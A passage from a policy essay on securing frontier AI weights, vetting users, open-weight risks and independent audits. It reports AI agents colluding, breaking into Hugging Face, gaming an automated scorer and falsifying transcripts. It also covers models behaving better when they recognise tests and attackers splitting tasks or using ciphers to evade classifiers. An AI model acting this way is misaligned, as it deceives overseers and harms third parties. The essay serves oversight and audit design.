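Chip controls do little against a small group that already has a model's weights, so the obvious remedy is to keep such groups from getting them. A few companies do this today for their most capable models by selling access without releasing the weights. These companies also decide what the models will do and for whom. Everyone else has to trust them to guard the weights competently and to keep refusing dangerous work when refusing costs them money.

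### When it is reasonable to trust a holder

Trust is easier to justify when few organisations hold a model. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three holders and 40% with ten.

The holder also needs the right incentives. A developer has a strong reason to guard its weights because, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains, a thief could acquire many of the model's abilities without paying to develop them. But the developer has no commercial reason to spend more on security than it expects to save. Suppose a theft would cost the company $10 billion and the public $100 billion, and a $500 million security measure would cut the chance of theft by two percentage points. The measure would save the public $2 billion on average but the company only $200 million, so the company would lose money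 by buying it. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in security measures of this kind.

Developers have even less incentive to prioritize safety when it means turning away customers or delaying a product. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes the risks of AI worse.

Outsiders need to see enough of the holder's conduct to notice a broken promise. They can see a company's products, but normally not which of its staff can copy the weights or when a training run began. The holder also has to lose more than it gains by breaking the promise. Gomes (2026) observes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that legal liability gives companies a reason to be careful but does not address misuse by non-commercial groups. Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay out more than it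 is worth, and an engineered epidemic could do far more damage than that.

### Refusing requests and vetting users

Users can sometimes get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) describes how hackers backed by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They split the work into small tasks and misled the model into treating them as legitimate. Anthropic became suspicious in September 2025. Over the next ten days it traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them and warned the targets. A few of the attacks succeeded.

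Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that such tricks work because the filter learns about the user's purpose only from what the user writes. Because the same answer can serve a researcher or an attacker, a filter that sees only the text will block some researchers and help some attackers wherever the developer draws the line. Wybitul would therefore add information that is harder to fake, namely a verified credential:

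1. The developer defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials each one requires.
2. The model starts to answer, and a classifier checks whether the answer falls into one of the categories.
3. If it does, the system looks up the user's credentials. It then either lets the model continue or stops it and tells the user which credential is missing.

Users would need no credential for everyday questions, and the system would refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone. For the high-risk categories, Wybitul suggests starting with an organisational email address and confirmation from an authorised person at the institution. When the classifier's result was uncertain, the model would finish its answer and the system would keep a more detailed log for later review.

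The classifier can be a separate program, as in current services. Developers usually make it smaller than the main model to avoid slowing down every answer, so an attacker may be able to write a request that the model can interpret but the classifier cannot, for example in a cipher. Wybitul proposes building the detector into the model instead. Developers would train a small module only on examples from the risky field, and train a gate to switch the module on when the model needed that knowledge. The gate's activity would serve as the alarm. Researchers have had promising results with specialised modules in smaller models, but this design needs testing in large ones.

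A classifier on a busy service would make many mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of 100 million harmless answers a day, it would interrupt 100,000 of them. Credentials also shut out capable people with no recognised institution behind them, a drawback Wybitul acknowledges.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic has given selected organisations early access. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with founding partners including Microsoft, Google and Apple, and later grew to around 200 organisations, among them NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Within weeks, the project had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, though defenders benefit only once someone repairs them.

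Vetting establishes who a user is, but not what they intend or whether someone else has taken over their account. If 200 organisations each gave 20 people access, 4,000 people would have it. If each person had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing their access or having their password stolen, the chance of at least one incident in a year would be about 33%. The hackers in the 2025 case were collecting user names and passwords. But the developer can at least close a misused account.

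### How well the companies guard the weights

In early December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3 of RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights, too low to stop the standard operations of a leading cyber power. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the ratings came from two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not confirm them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already said in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state hackers. Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the required level.

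Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that the companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures would slow research, so they have a commercial reason to put them off. Anne Neuberger, a former senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said the laboratories should be required to do much more.

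The companies have taken some of these steps. According to a 2025 account summarised in Babel's *FT*, OpenAI kept much of its technology on computers cut off from the internet and checked fingerprints at the doors of some rooms. To protect the weights, it allowed only specifically approved connections to the internet. It also restricted knowledge of new projects, so staff working on the o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office.

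Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number of fixes is evidence that Anthropic has worked on security, but also that its systems had many problems.

Two incidents in October 2026 tested these defences. The first involved Cathedral, a security start-up taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Its researchers tried for several days to break in and failed. They then used AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through third-party business software, as TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes. The agents reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages, some of them about Anthropic's advanced models, but not the weights or source code.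 Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral sells security services to the US government, so it gains when the threat looks serious. But Inc. Russia reports that Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, read the findings, called them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* mentions an earlier warning from an Anthropic developer who resigned publicly in September and accused the company of taking unjustified risks by discussing critical work on ordinary messaging services such as Slack.

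The other incident was physical. 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic* reports the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room that a company executive used. He has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the accusation is true, the company's entry checks could not have stopped him, because he was allowed to be in the building.

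Nobody has shown that a state has stolen either company's models, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that the *Financial Times* report contained no evidence of such a theft. But copying a model leaves the original in place, so the lack of evidence is reassuring only to the extent that the companies' monitoring would detect copying.

The companies' own security also relies on cryptography. After finding weaknesses in widely used encryption, OpenAI and Anthropic moved the replacement of their own systems' encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

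### Promises kept and dropped

Anthropic has the best-documented record of promises about dangerous models. In 2025 its policy sorted models by the dangers they posed, including how much they could help someone make biological weapons. If a model reached a higher level before the matching protections were ready, the company had to weaken the model or postpone its release. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes an early test of that policy in February 2025, when the safety team warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might be useful for making such weapons. Amodei, the chief executive, kept to the policy and delayed the release, even though rivals were about to release models and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and the company released it.

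In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. Its next slowdown pledge applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software developer. Such a pledge is easy to make because it will rarely take effect. If five rivals each independently had a 50% chance of agreeing, all five would agree about 3% of the time.

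On 30 November 2026 Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, to improve security and the model's behaviour. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he would extend the delay if progress was too slow, and that he called a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also held back the general release of some new models until it had better systems for detecting misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

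The Tech Trenches essay objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company also decides when the work is good enough and what counts as safety research exempt from the 14-day rule. The essay accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic mentioned one of "more than a month" in the filing for its stock-market listing in October, where a false statement carries legal risk. No comparable penalty applies if Anthropic ends the delay before its security has improved.

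The benefit of the delay is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which may partly explain why that figure is less than six weeks. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), calls the essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough.

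Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay. The same filing had warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic relative to its competitors and cost it revenue. A public company that has told its shareholders this may find it harder to choose a longer delay.

Twelve days before the announcement, a statement organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety had called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the commitments dropped in February. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from people who otherwise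 disagree about how fast AI should develop. The signatures are evidence of lost trust, but not evidence that Anthropic handles misuse worse than its competitors.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not. Anyone relying on the company therefore has to ask how much it would have to sacrifice to keep a particular promise. A week's delay during a funding round is good evidence that it would accept another short delay, but weak evidence that it would accept a year-long pause. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says that voluntary commitments are not enough and asks for legal standards that bind the whole industry.

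### The cryptographic findings withheld in December 2026

Developers are sometimes the first to learn dangerous information. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum encryption, and are unrelated to the lattice results that Anthropic published in November.

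The public can check almost none of this. Outside cryptographers could read the proofs in the lattice papers and judge the danger, but here they have to trust the companies and a few officials. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid and said there was no immediate danger. Google and Mozilla have also committed to changes that cost them money. According to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, they announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography. Neither Whitehouse's statement nor the move from P-256 shows how serious the weaknesses are, but both make it unlikely that the companies invented them.

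According to the same HeadTopics article, the NSA had asked both companies to limit this research to small, defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency. The companies have not announced a pause, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that they appear to be continuing their tests. Both companies say they are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. By including internal models, the companies are treating their own staff as possible misusers.

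The companies' case for continuing draws on *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution about publishing a discovery where engineers need time to repair systems in use. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography.

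Two laboratories found such weaknesses separately, which supports her point. If five other groups each had an independent 10% chance per month of finding the same thing, the secret would have about a 4% chance of lasting six months. Secrecy can therefore allow time for repairs, but probably not much. It also limits scrutiny. She attributes much of the strength of modern cryptography to decades of open research and criticism, and outside researchers cannot criticise a result they have not seen. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, the panel that assessed the lattice results, has asked laboratories to tell cryptographers which systems resisted attack as well as which ones failed, and how hard the laboratories tried to break them.

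Secrecy also leads to rumours. Knodel wishes people had waited for Anthropic to publish its lattice papers in November instead of speculating about them. One man who said he had been briefed posted a hash of the main paper's title to prove that he knew it without revealing it. By the next morning someone had recovered the title. A hash conceals a text only if nobody can guess the text, because an outsider can hash likely guesses until one matches. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this. A laboratory could publish such a hash of a withheld finding, then reveal the text and the number later to show that it had the finding when it published the hash. This would not prove that the laboratory had in the meantime kept the finding from people who would misuse it.

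The NSA, which received the findings, has mixed interests too. It protects American government communications but also intercepts foreign ones, so it has reasons both to repair a weakness and to exploit it. In this case it publicly urged a faster move to new encryption, which would make the weaknesses less useful to every spy agency, including the NSA.

### When the holder may be the misuser

Protecting a model's weights from theft does not stop their holder from misusing the model. A developer's staff may have access to versions without the filters used in the public one, and a government may be too important a customer for the developer to refuse.

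Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who may set limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to security. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November,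 according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

The government's worry is reasonable, because an army that depends on a model does not want a private company to be able to alter or withdraw it during a war. But the same power would let a developer stop a government from misusing the model. Anyone who fears misuse by one of them will want the other to have the final say. Splitting control between them, for instance with a threshold key, would require both to give up the power to act alone, and in this dispute the government would not accept even limits written into its agreement with the company.

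Penalties also work poorly against a government. A company can lose customers or a lawsuit, and Anthropic suffered consequences for its refusal. The agencies it refused risked at most an adverse ruling, and they could take their work to a competitor with fewer objections. Where a government is the likely misuser, a developer's promise to restrict it therefore depends on how well the courts protect the developer from retaliation.

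Governments can conceal inconvenient findings too. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise in October 2024, part of a NIST programme, in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to get round AI systems' safeguards. NIST never published the report on the exercise. People familiar with the matter said NIST withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming administration.

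This matters for proposals to give the state a larger role in guarding the models. Rosen argues that the laboratories would benefit from classified assessments of foreign threats and from the government's security expertise, and Gekker and colleagues also propose vetting staff with access to sensitive abilities. Officials who decide which employees may handle the weights could keep out spies, but also people likely to object to a government's plans.

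### What open weights change

Everything so far assumes that only a few organisations hold the dangerous ability. This assumption fails once a developer publishes the weights of a model with that ability.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by only a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap can be wider for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. A vetted programme therefore gives defenders a head start of roughly three to seven months. To repair the 10,000 flaws that Project Glasswing found in its first weeks within three months, they would have to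 fix about 110 a day.

Developers decide for themselves whether to publish a model's weights. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra tests. The company fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks as a test, and released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Others have since published hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

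OpenAI's standard has a weakness even when a developer applies it honestly, because every release raises the level against which the next developer compares its model. If each new model could be 5% more dangerous than the last and still pass, the tenth release after the first could be 63% more dangerous than the first.

A developer can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking skill overlaps with general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. A buyer could also fine-tune the published model on the missing material.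 Wybitul cites research in which many methods for removing knowledge after training hid the knowledge without erasing it.

Most countries cannot train advanced models themselves, and downloading one may be their only way to avoid depending on foreign providers. Gomes therefore draws a different conclusion from the spread of open weights, arguing that restricting downloads without offering an alternative pushes users towards smuggled chips, foreign services and unsupervised copies. Regulators then see less, and the risk may not fall. Gomes also cites evidence that closed services are vulnerable. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

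The evidence for this displacement is weaker than the argument for it. Some of the evidence concerns chip smuggling, which is a response to controls on hardware, not weights. Another part is a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools, but using a chatbot against company policy is very different from planning an attack. The fine-tuning example also omits that OpenAI can inspect what customers submit for fine-tuning and withdraw the service, whereas the publisher of a downloaded model can do neither.

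Gomes would keep weights widely available and move the checks into the chips, using guarantee processors and enclaves. Guarantee processors do not yet exist, and older chips without them would still run published weights. Another option in the paper, monitored cloud services with subsidised access, needs no new hardware. It could keep many hospitals, universities and small companies on systems where someone can notice misuse, but a person planning an attack would still choose to download the weights.

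## Having independent auditors check developers

Outsiders can check few of a developer's promises, but an auditor can look inside the company and report what it finds without publishing details that would help a thief or a competitor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for such audits. Brundage works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits.

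### From the claim to the follow-up

Suppose a developer says that its model gives no useful help with making biological weapons. An audit of that claim would go roughly as follows:

1. The auditor and the developer fix the claim. They settle which version of the model it covers, whether the safety filter is on, and what counts as useful help. The auditor should be free to choose the measures, because a developer will tend to prefer ones it already passes.
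2. The auditor gets access. To learn what a thief could do with stolen weights, it needs the model without its filter. It may also need internal records and interviews with staff. Company laptops and guarded rooms help protect the developer's secrets, but the developer should not be able to watch the tests, or it could train the model to pass them.
3. The auditor tests the model with its own questions, repeats a sample of the developer's tests, and compares the written procedures with what staff actually did.
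4. The auditor reports what it examined, how confident it is and what it could not see. The developer may correct factual errors. The public may get a shortened version, while the board and sometimes a regulator get the full one.
5. The auditor follows up. It checks whether the developer has fixed the faults, and withdraws its conclusion if the model or the filter changes enough to invalidate it.

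An audit can be useless if the claim it checks is badly chosen. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior.

An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. Developers run many versions at once, including internal ones and ones made for particular customers, and the public version may be the safest. A developer may also relax a filter after the audit, or protect its public service well but its stored weights badly. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company.

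### What an auditor can certify

An auditor can fairly easily confirm that a developer followed a procedure, though the procedure itself may be weak. The auditor reads the release checklist and the record of the decision, then asks the staff involved whether the documents match what happened.

Certifying that a model has a property such as refusing to help with weapons requires testing, and testing can only put an upper bound on the risk. If an auditor makes 300 independent attempts to get forbidden help and all of them fail, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed. If the true success rate is 0.5%, the model still has a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests, and an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once.

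To certify that a developer has hidden nothing, an auditor has to account for everything the developer could have done. One method is compute accounting, which compares the computing a company's chips could have done with the work in its records. A company with 100,000 chips has nine million chip-days in 90 days. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take about 174,000 chip-days at the H100 speed assumed earlier. If the records leave 2% of the computing unexplained, or 180,000 chip-days, the company could have trained such a model in secret.

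### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. Their cost figures are their own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Remote testing with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
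| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, records of decisions and computing, interviews across departments | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Weights, training data, internal messages about safety, and any process the auditor asks to see | Sabotaged monitoring and compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs and tests of the chips | Entirely new ways to cheat, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

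They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all advanced developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they described level 4 as infeasible, but thought that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

The difficulty comes from what the auditor must assume about the company. At level 2, the auditor assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. At level 4, it assumes that a rich and determined company will take every chance to cheat, so it cannot rely on logs the company wrote or machines the company controls. It needs chips that can report reliably on what they are running, and a way to check the chips for tampering, such as taking a sample of them apart. It also needs software that traces each model back to the computing that produced it, with a mathematical proof that the software works as specified.

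Little of this equipment is ready. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried a method that lets a developer and an evaluator run a test inside an enclave without revealing their secrets to each other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. An audited company also has physical access to its own servers, which leaves its enclaves open to the cheap attacks described earlier.

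### Which rules are binding

Only one American state law on advanced AI, Illinois SB 315, requires regular outside audits. Large developers must undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The laws in New York and California, summarised in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), rely mainly on publication and incident reports.

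| Rule | Start | Main requirement | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | Yes |
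| White House accord | September 2026, with deadlines added in December | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | No |

Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law, and the FRONTIER Act is only a draft. The White House accord is a set of voluntary pledges by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies also agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams by the end of December and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. They "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same January date.

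The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December date by signing a contract. OpenAI may already have done enough, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessments it announced in November support its commitments under the accord.

Even a binding annual audit can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model or its surrounding software can make parts of an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose reviewing training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing parts automatically.

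### What METR found at OpenAI

The most detailed outside examination of a developer in 2026 concerned an attack that no human had ordered. In July OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which could not be completed as intended. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many began to communicate and then broke into the AI company Hugging Face. An auditor investigating misuse by people would face many of the same difficulties with access and evidence.

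Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and excluded several subjects, including how well its safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended and how it planned to prevent another. The investigators could ask for data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either.

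The company supplied more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could pass tasks they could not solve honestly. Some had also researched how to falsify their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another, though every case the investigators found was a small trial.

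The investigators' access made a large difference to these results. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set. To check whether the new set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

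That check could not reveal messages missing from the board itself. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained control of systems that could have let them delete or alter entries, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought such changes unlikely but could not rule them out.

Nobody could read that much material in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators also found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

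METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's service. The computing alone is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire level 1 audit, so their figures may be too low for incidents on this scale.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. In return, METR could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions. METR wrote that, except where noted, it had not. A reader who trusts METR therefore knows that the redactions did not reverse the findings.

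The investigation covered a single incident. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says it was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro.

Outside assessors have examined other companies too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The Decoder reports that the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Brundage and colleagues write that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. This is good evidence that outside testing can improve a product, but it does not show how many problems the testers missed.

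### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

Since October 2026, evaluators have been working inside companies for longer periods. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

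OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November gives four organisations narrower assignments:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.
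- METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

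Most of these assessments concern what a model might do on its own rather than what people might do with it. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish. None of the assignments described here centres on whether a state could steal the model's weights.

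### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that pays its auditor can replace it with a more lenient one. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of five auditors has an independent 20% chance of missing the danger. If the developer can consult all five in private and publish only the result it likes, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one that passes the model.

An evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent, because it needs the company to grant it access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. In an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published text.

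Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what the investigators examine. The magazine is not a neutral critic, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms it objects to come largely from the companies' and evaluators' own announcements. Goodfire's position is also awkward because, according to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the company down.

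Companies have begun to adopt some protections. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues would go further. They propose standard contracts, which would make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. A levy on developers could fund the audits, and a regulator could assign the auditors. Companies could then no longer choose their own auditors, but the regulator would need enough expertise to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

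### When tests give the wrong answer

Evaluators often struggle to build a test that measures what they want to know, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). It is also hard to predict how people will use a model. Testing single questions, for example, does little to measure the risk from an attacker who splits a plan into harmless-looking parts across several accounts. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how it processed the results, so two competent auditors could publish different figures for the same model.

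Auditors can reduce this problem by testing the whole service, including its filters and account checks, and by comparing their predictions with later incidents. Some uncertainty will remain, because dangerous uses are rare and attackers change their methods.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research reports finding, in joint work with OpenAI, that awareness of evaluation affects how models behave. Suppose a model gives forbidden help in 5% of real attempts to get it but in only 0.1% of the tests it recognises, and it recognises 90% of tests. The auditor will measure a failure rate of about 0.6%, roughly an eighth of the true rate.

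More realistic tests help, but a more capable model may recognise those too. Auditors can also study records of real use, which the model had less reason to treat as a test. Apollo's work at OpenAI, for example, includes checking whether models tried to undermine controls during ordinary internal use. Another method is to examine the model's internal activity for signs that it is holding back. Both methods require more access than the public service gives an auditor.

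### Employees who talk to auditors

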